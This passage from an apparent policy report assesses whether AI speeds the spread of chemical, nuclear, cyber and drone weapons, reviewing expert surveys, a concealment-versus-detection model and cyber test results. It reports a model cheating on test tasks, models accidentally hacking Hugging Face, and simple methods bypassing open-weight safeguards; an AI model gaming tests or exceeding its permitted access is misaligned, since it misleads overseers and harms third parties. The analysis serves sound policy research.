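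Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not how poisonous its suggestions were. The predictions at the top of such a list are especially doubtful, because sorting by predicted toxicity moves the model's overestimates up along with the real poisons. Still, known agents reappeared in the list, which suggests that the scores carried some information.

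The model in this experiment generated descriptions of molecules, which belong to the research stage of the pathway. The other four stages would still have to be completed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* was apparently referring to this experiment, and overstating its result, when it said that recent discoveries had "proven" that AI could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons".

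Long lists of molecules are no longer remarkable. Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026), in *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database*, released 12 billion AI-generated molecules for drug discovery, 300,000 times as many as on the 2022 list. Finding out which candidates people can make, and which of those work, takes more work than generating them. If making and testing each one took a chemist a week (an invented figure), the 40,000 molecules on the 2022 list would take about 770 years.

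An attacker needs only one new chemical that works, but attackers who just want a lethal one can already choose from known agents. A new agent is mainly useful for getting past control lists or detectors, which seems more likely to be the aim of a state or an unusually capable group than of a beginner.

### Ingredients, routes and remote laboratories

Fifteen specialists spent 2025 studying what AI means for the chemical weapons treaty, and published their findings in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that limited access to precursors (the ingredient chemicals) and the need for practical experience and specialised equipment have traditionally held back illicit production of highly toxic chemicals.

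AI mostly affects the first of these. Planning software can work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and propose the reactions in between, which used to depend heavily on a chemist's experience. Some of this software runs on the user's own computer, and some vendors do little or nothing to check who their customers are.

The software could also weaken controls on precursors. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, but it most closely monitors those on its schedules. A program that finds a route through unlisted ingredients would help a buyer avoid attention. The working group therefore recommends that the OPCW consider using the same kind of software to look for such routes and to map the thousands of possible relatives of known agents that fall outside present controls. This is sensible, but it amounts to repeating the 2022 experiment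 in more detail, and the OPCW would have to guard the results very carefully.

Most of the work of making a chemical weapon remains after the synthesis route has been designed. Bajema and Zarka note that large quantities of precursors remain hard to get, and that anyone who handles them risks poisoning or discovery.

Remote laboratories could change more than planning software does. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. Researchers at RAND have identified 15 organisations that offer this. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. A customer with design software and access to a remote laboratory could in principle design a molecule and have it made without handling ingredients or owning equipment. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would then see only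 part of the activity.

That would be convergence in the strict sense, but it has mostly not happened yet. Automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research. Bajema and Zarka found that automated chemistry lags behind automated biology because complicated reaction conditions and safety requirements keep people involved. Remote laboratories also provide a new opportunity to catch misuse, since the operator receives every instruction and can check both the customer and the request.

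The OPCW's working group reviewed published research and heard 26 presentations. Its findings describe what the software can do, but the group did not measure uplift, which is how much better a would-be weapon-maker does with the software. Company safety tests may not fill this gap. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from osint4cbrne, a newsletter on chemical and other unconventional weapons, criticizes tests of the most advanced models for examining biology in detail and mostly neglecting chemistry. The newsletter is a weak source for such a broad claim, but companies do sometimes combine the two fields. OpenAI, for example, gives a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk together, and a reader cannot tell how much of it rests on chemistry.

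### A year of asking experts

Bajema and Zarka's study, dated September 2025 and released by their institute in January 2026, is the broadest attempt to compare the three kinds of weapon. They reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists, then sent out a survey of about 150 questions in which respondents rated statements on a scale and added comments. Finally, they held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed plausible developments over the next five to ten years.

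The published appendix gives the results in words, without scores. The table condenses what it and the main text report about each stage.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Helps with simulation and components, but offers little to states with mature designs | Very useful for designing proteins and generating ideas | Useful for predicting toxicity and proposing molecules |
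| Acquisition | Helps find suppliers but cannot provide fissile material | Helps find materials, within the limits of screening | Very useful for identifying ingredients |
| Production | Modest gains, mostly in non-nuclear parts | Survey and workshop disagree | Improves processes, but handling still takes skill |
| Weaponisation | Improves simulation and reliability | Little help, because data are scarce and organisms are hard to keep alive | Some help with devices, less with purity and stability |
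| Delivery | Improves guidance and targeting | Helps with planning, but results remain unpredictable | Helps with planning |

Survey respondents thought AI and automation would help a great deal in scaling up biological production, especially for well-resourced actors. But the list of trends from the expert discussions describes AI as having "limited impact" on scaling up, and Bajema and Zarka do not reconcile the two. The disagreement matters because production is one of the stages where novices struggle. Perhaps automation mainly helps those who already have a production plant.

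On biology more generally, the experts regarded benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, as an emerging risk, though many pointed out that making DNA is only one of many steps. They doubted that AI could make a weapon that precisely targets an ethnic group, since genetic markers unique to one group are rare. They expected AI to be most helpful to scientists who know biology but not weaponisation, and to state programmes seeking new agents. These scientists resemble the people with some university training identified in the previous section. In chemistry, too, the experts expected people with some training to benefit most.

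For all three weapon types, respondents expected the largest near-term effects to come from operational planning and disinformation. An AI-written campaign could spread panic after a small attack, or convince people of a chemical attack that never happened. Such campaigns add to the danger but do not help anyone obtain weapons.

### Why "evolution"

Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect on these weapons has so far been evolutionary rather than revolutionary, making parts of the work faster or cheaper without removing the main barriers. For nuclear weapons, the main barrier is producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, which takes large plants, a great deal of money and years of practice. For chemical weapons, the main barriers are obtaining precursors and handling them safely. For biological weapons, the main barrier is keeping organisms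 alive and effective. All three also require tacit knowledge and the intent to acquire a weapon.

They also describe an organisational obstacle that is often left out of discussions of AI. People who can build a specialised AI model rarely work in the same team as people who understand warheads or pathogens, and secrecy makes it harder to bring them together. Automation also requires new tacit knowledge, because somebody has to learn to run the machines.

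This verdict rests on opinion, because there are very few known cases of anyone using AI in such a programme. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured experts who advise governments. These experts know a lot about past programmes, but they may share blind spots about how a new one would work.

The samples were also small, with only 17 answers to some chemical questions. If 10 of 17 people agree with a statement, that is a 59 per cent majority, but even in a random sample, which this was not, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 78 per cent. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether "most respondents agreed" means 10 people or 16.

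In a related field, specialists who forecast the results of the Active Site laboratory trial expected AI to help beginners much more than it measurably did. Their error is a reason to distrust confident forecasts generally, including sceptical ones.

Some of the reasons for the verdict will last longer than others. The experts' complaints about unreliable answers already apply less than they did. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect tacit knowledge to matter less if AI can control capable robots. The need for fissile material is a more lasting obstacle, because a better model does not make uranium easier to enrich in the way that it makes a paper easier to understand. The verdict is therefore most secure for nuclear weapons and least secure for the early stages of developing biological and chemical weapons.

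### Are chemical weapons spreading?

The OPCW has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that a state has declared, so by that measure chemical weapons have receded. Nobody has a reliable count over time of undeclared stocks or of chemical weapons efforts by armed groups.

The ability to design toxic molecules and plan how to make them is spreading. Anyone can download some of the software, which exists in its present form because of AI. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought these tools were improving rapidly. But no one has published yearly figures for how many people could use them to make a weapon, so there is no basis for saying that the spread is accelerating.

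If chemical weapons do become more common, AI will not be the only possible cause. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. This cut could make such weapons easier to keep or acquire even if AI had no effect.

### Fissile material and 3D printing

A state might assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory that is hard to spot, but enrichment and reprocessing plants are easier to find because they are large or give off detectable traces. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on fissile material, which is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain and the best warning that a state is trying to build one.

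AI could help with nuclear weapon design, but a group with no fissile material still could not build a weapon. The help could matter more to a country that already has the technology. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce fissile material and have chosen not to build weapons. If one of them changed its mind, AI could save it time in the later stages.

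3D printing might affect the production of fissile material. Allison and Herzog worry that states could print parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and so avoid both export controls and the need for a conspicuous factory. Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected printing and robotics to bring only modest gains, mainly in non-nuclear components, and doubted that they would help much with the most sensitive parts, such as the plutonium core. A state that printed good centrifuge parts would still need uranium, a building, electricity and people who could keep the machines running.

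Much of the danger from printing would remain without AI, although printing is often cited as an example of AI convergence. A printer can follow a design that an engineer drew by hand. AI's contribution is the quality or speed it adds to design and printing, and neither study measures that.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of how new technology might affect secret nuclear programmes. In it, technologies that help a state hide its work compete with those that help others detect it. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast.

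**The gap.** The model gives each side a score. *P* is the ability to hide a programme and *D* the ability to detect one. In 2025 *P* is 20 and *D* is 50. Allison and Herzog call the difference the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI = *P* − *D*

It starts at −30, which means that detection is well ahead.

**Hiding improves along an S-curve.** Companies keep improving AI and manufacturing for commercial reasons, so *P* rises smoothly, almost exponentially at first, and then levels off near a ceiling of 120. After *t* years it is:

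*P* = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* depends on the scenario. At first, *P* doubles about every three years in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI".

Detection improves in steps because governments tend to upgrade their monitoring after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the basic version, *D* rises to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Solving the equations shows that hiding overtakes detection after about 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest.

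**The gap determines the chance of getting caught.** The formula is:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is about 89 per cent when hiding is five points behind, 55 per cent when the two sides are level, and 21 per cent when hiding is five points ahead. It never drops below 10 per cent, because a leak or a lucky discovery is always possible.

**The total risk also depends on how often attempts occur.** The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. It multiplies this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts. A standard formula converts that number into the probability of at least one undetected attempt.

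Allison and Herzog then vary two things. The first is a "moonshot", a programme of three large, early upgrades to detection. The second is opportunism, where more states make attempts once hiding is far enough ahead of detection, until the rate of attempts approaches four times its starting level. The table shows the probability of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Scenario | Basic | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
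|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works very well if states get better at hiding nuclear programs slowly, but hardly at all if they do so very fast. In the fast case, Allison and Herzog put more hope in controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

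Allison and Herzog stress uncertainty as much as any of these percentages. Nobody knows the true growth rate, and small differences compound. By year 4, *P* is about 40 in the slowest scenario and 115 in the fastest. The two then draw closer because the model gives them the same ceiling. Allison and Herzog's band of uncertainty keeps widening, however, because they also vary the timing and size of improvements on both sides. A government planning ten years ahead could not be sure which side would be winning.

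### What the model assumes

Allison and Herzog chose the scores' starting values to reflect a general view that detection is ahead, and took the growth rates from other fields: the spread of 3D printing, the doubling of transistors on a chip, and the pace of general AI progress. The scores do not measure anything an inspector could observe. If an AI model can do tasks twice as long as before, a state does not necessarily become twice as able to hide an enrichment plant.

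The rate of attempts has somewhat better support. Allison and Herzog count two secret programmes that began after 1991 and later came to light, or about 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out programmes that were never discovered, which are the ones the model is about.

The assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year also limits how much AI can change the model's results. It gives an expected 0.5 attempts over ten years, and because the chance of detection is at least 10 per cent, the expected number of undetected attempts cannot exceed 0.45 without opportunism. The fastest scenario already reaches 0.40. The jump from 33 to 76 per cent comes from assuming that more states would try. Allison and Herzog say they chose the values for this assumption for plausibility, without a precedent to base them on.

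The moonshot succeeds almost completely in the slowest scenario partly because the calculation stops at ten years. After the three upgrades, *D* is 82, and *P* passes 82 after about 10.3 years. Without further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would rise to about 0.2 by year 15. Early investment gains about four years in this scenario, which is valuable but not a permanent solution.

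Allison and Herzog also make two incompatible statements about the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but elsewhere they report that lowering it from 25 to 5 per cent would raise the risk by about a quarter. The equation supports the second statement. It also shows that a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would cut the risk by only about 6 per cent, so raising the minimum chance of detection is a weaker policy tool than the first statement suggests.

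The most important assumption is probably the ceiling on hiding, which Allison and Herzog use to represent physical limits, including the difficulty of producing material. They set it at 120 and test only values from 100 to 140, all far above the 59 that detection reaches with ordinary upgrades. With these values, hiding must eventually overtake detection unless detection improves a great deal. If enrichment still needs the vast infrastructure that Bajema and Zarka describe, the ceiling might belong below 50, and hiding would then never overtake detection in any scenario.

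The two studies also disagree about whether a lack of data will hold AI back. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to struggle with nuclear weapons because the useful data are secret. Allison and Herzog reply, in effect, that companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science, and that the models become competent at weapons work as a by-product. This is plausible for calculation and simulation, but less so for the practical details that weapons laboratories have never published.

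Research could settle some of these questions. Engineers could test whether AI and 3D printing reduce the floor space, power use or emissions of an enrichment plant. To measure concealment directly, analysts could search for simulated secret sites, some planned with AI and some without. Historians could compare how long past programmes ran before anyone noticed them, and governments could add new cases as they emerge. Much of this work would have to stay secret, so the public may learn the results late.

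### Nuclear weapons: more states or better arsenals?

The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine since public chatbots appeared, and there is no known case of AI helping a new state towards the bomb. The count would not include a well-hidden programme, but there is no sign that nuclear weapons are spreading to more states, let alone that the spread is accelerating.

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, so vertical proliferation is under way. AI may be contributing through simulation, maintenance and missile guidance, and several of these states are already testing or using it in early warning and targeting. But Bajema and Zarka's experts expected it to add little to the warhead designs of established nuclear powers, which perfected them long ago, and the build-up has political causes that would exist without AI. If AI does begin to affect the spread of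 nuclear weapons, it will probably do so first in a country that already knows how to enrich uranium and finds that it can do this in a smaller, less visible plant.

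## Cyber weapons and how quickly AI models spread

A cyber weapon is software, so it avoids most of the physical obstacles to making chemical and nuclear weapons, such as enriching uranium or handling poisons. Anyone who has a finished program can copy it for free. AI can also do more of the work than it can with chemical or nuclear weapons, because a model that writes and runs code can carry out a long attack on its own, at least in tests. If AI is speeding up the spread of any weapon, the effect should be easiest to see with cyber weapons.

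### What AI adds, and what still limits an attacker

Many attacks start with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it shouldn't. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. AI is improving at both, and it also lets one person run many operations at once.

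Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy, so AI that helps with many tasks could change it deeply. This fits the five-stage calculation in the first section, where a modest gain at every stage beat a large gain at one stage.

An attacker still needs a way into the target's network and has to avoid detection once inside. Cyber weapons also go out of date, because an exploit stops working on every computer whose owner installs the fix, whereas an artillery shell in storage will probably still work next year.

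Tests often leave these limits out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the attacks begin after the intruder has gained access, that nobody is defending the network, and that the model is not penalized for triggering alerts. Success on a range is therefore a better guide to what would happen on a neglected network than on a well-guarded one.

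### Evidence from tests and real attacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. Epoch AI combined about fifteen standard tests, most of them about exploits, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. In three of ten attempts, it also completed an AISI simulated attack that no other model had completed.

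The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

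*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a later experiment on software that people use. It tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

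Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on the research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, which a beginner might not manage. They spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, and an update fixed it on 27 October.

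Benchmark scores are limited evidence of a model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a widely used test. Epoch AI had already judged that test close to saturated, meaning that top models score about as high as its flaws allow. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular but cheated on other tasks.

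Real attacks provide less evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach is good evidence of what the models can do, because the target was a real company, but it involved no malicious user. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is a forecast, and some signatories sell AI or security products.

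### How a capability passes from a few firms to everyone

AI models spread most directly through open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters (its weights) so that anyone can download and run it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this once other people have copies, and those people can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

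Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened the model's safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple methods to get past the safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues had a similar experience when their attacks on Firefox triggered no refusals.

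Running an open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

Distillation is a less visible route. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, which can save much of the cost of working out how to produce them. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. How much it helped them is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one American official considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people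 familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The third route is theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its full capability without waiting for anyone else to catch up, whereas distillation produces only an imitation of the original.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts estimate how quickly abilities spread by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and calculating the lag since a closed model first reached that score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used this method to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general benchmarks and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier general estimates, and The Decoder reported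 a cyber estimate by Lyptus Research.

| Source | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| The Decoder, models up to early 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 |

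The method is sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose the best closed model scores 75 in May and a better one scores 80 in September (the figures are invented). If an open model scores 75 in November, it is six months behind. If it scores 76, the first closed model to score at least that high is September's, and the lag falls to two months.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

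The *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the model's overall and cyber abilities with those of closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December in overall ability and one from February in cyber, so it was about six months behind overall but only four in cyber. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the table that cyber skills spread more slowly than others. The figures from October and December also describe different open models, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November.

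Extrapolating a lag is even riskier. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one general index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of cyber task AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimated the lag at 5.7 months, so open models could do tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean they could do only tasks a quarter as long. All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out any stronger models companies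 are still testing.

### Chips and remote computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow Chinese developers. The controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

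Some evidence suggests that a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). US chip controls probably explain part of that difference, but American companies have also spent far more. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

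That change would increase the lag just before the next release from nine months to 15 if each release arrived three months behind the best closed model and nobody else released a better open one.

AISI, however, found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while the export controls were in force. The controls did not stop Chinese developers from catching up somewhat, but this does not prove that they failed, because the lag might have disappeared without them. Distillation helps explain the catch-up, because a company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model needs less computing power of its own.

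Chip controls also target one country, although anyone can download open weights. The controls don't limit the spread of models that people have already downloaded, or of American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind. A ban on releasing open weights would address the spread more directly, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated one and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its report gives examples of what people would lose under a ban, including a crop-disease tool that farmers in East Africa use offline.

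### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which makes them harder to fix than ordinary software flaws because everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it.

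The companies also said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the announcement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent.

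The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. But Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

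Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, so others with similar models probably can too. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If open-weight models acquire this skill six to seven months after the companies' unreleased ones, they will have it around the same date. This estimate is rough because none of the published lags measures code-breaking on its own, but it suggests that organisations planning to switch in the 2030s will be too late.

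### Do defenders gain as much?

AI can help defenders as well as attackers find software flaws, and defenders have several advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every user. They have also had access to the best models first. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

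Defenders benefit from using a new model before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 80 of them. If defenders use the model first and fix all 80, attackers who later get it will find little, because the remaining 20 are flaws it tends to miss. The curl result is what one would expect after such fixes. A better model could find some of the last 20, so defenders have to use each better model first too.

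Z.ai argues that restricting access helps only a few defenders, and that small security teams and volunteer developers should also have advanced tools, Baptista and Chen reported. The argument has some merit, because much of the world's software depends on people whom AI companies would not think to include in a restricted release. But an open release gives attackers the same tools on the same day, so defenders lose the head start that restricted access would give them.

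The main weakness in the case for defence is the time between finding a flaw and protecting users. The Firefox experiment exploited this delay, and the model used the published fixes to work out where to look. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Hospitals and water plants often take much longer to update because they cannot easily switch their systems off.

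Ament and colleagues declined to say which side open-weight models will favour overall. Defenders probably gain more where one organisation controls the software and can update it quickly, while attackers probably gain more where old systems stay in use for years. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for defence. Such a delay can last only a limited time. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that it was already too late to confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

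### Is the spread speeding up?

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is clearly spreading. In autumn 2026, anyone could download a model able to build working attacks on a current browser. Not long before, this had required a skilled team or special access to a closed model.

There is also better evidence of acceleration here than in biology, chemistry or nuclear engineering. Lyptus Research found that the doubling time for cyber tasks was 9.8 months when measured since 2019, but 5.7 months when measured since 2024. A shorter doubling time means a higher growth rate, which is the stricter of the two tests in the first section. This result describes the best models, which are mostly closed. But if the lag between closed and open models stays roughly constant, open models, which anyone can download, will show the same acceleration some months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably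 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July while open models had become more capable.

AI is clearly causing this spread in ability, since the models do the work. It is much less certain whether AI has made successful attacks more common. As with other weapons, counts of known cases are unreliable. The attackers who benefit most from private copies of a model are the hardest to count, because no company sees what they ask it to do.

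## AI in drones and targeting: more autonomy, more lethality?

Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). AI changes what drones can do, though armies don't need it to build them in such numbers. Software can fly a drone for part of its route, find a target and steer the drone into it after the operator has lost contact. Other software, used far from the front, proposes targets for people to approve. Both kinds may make an army more lethal, but lethality can be measured in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls.

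### In, on and out of the loop

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) distinguishes three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot use lethal force until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is on.

This report's earlier definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, closely follows a US Defense Department directive, though states have not agreed on a common definition. A weapon with a human on the loop can meet this report's definition, because the attack can go ahead without the human doing anything. Autonomy also doesn't require AI. Creutz gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack according to preset rules.

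The level of human control can change during a flight. A pilot who controls the drone at launch may have no control once the radio link fails, so it helps to look at each step of an attack separately.

### One drone from launch to strike

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, that a pilot steers using its camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian companies were automating the pilot's tasks one at a time. It draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers.

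A drone first has to reach the right area. A pilot normally navigates by video and satellite positioning, which both need radio signals. Software can instead compare the camera's view of roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, as Ukraine's defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A simpler aid on some FPV drones holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area.

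The pilot usually searches for a target on a screen, but ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software could follow a mission loaded before launch and search a set zone for targets with no communication. In early 2025, most systems still relied on a person for at least part of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

Recognition software detects an object, classifies it and tracks its movement. CSIS reported that the software's range in combat had grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre. Decoys, fog and camouflage can still cause recognition errors. The categories ZIR recognises include tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. The lawfulness of an attack often depends on who is inside a vehicle, which recognising it as a minivan does not establish.

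In most systems, the pilot hands control to the software at target lock. In a demonstration by another company, The Fourth Law, the pilot chose a moving truck as the target and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and one algorithm tracked it while another flew the drone to it.

In *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, Litnarovych calls the last several hundred metres of a drone's attack the terminal phase. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through this phase. If the drone's link to the pilot survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. Without them, the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest point.

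### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer broadcasts radio noise that drowns out the signals between a drone and its pilot or navigation satellites. CSIS describes Russian jammers that protect an area of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. The pilot therefore loses control just before impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If it locks on to the target before entering the jammed area, its software has to guide it unaided for only those 11 seconds.

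Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and delays of two to three seconds make moving targets hard to hit. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Links can also fail for commercial or political reasons. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones, and after three days all missions that used it had reportedly failed.

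Both armies first responded to jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, rather than with onboard AI, according to the US Army War College's War Room (2025). The cable carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal and keeps a human in the loop, but it has to stretch all the way to the target.

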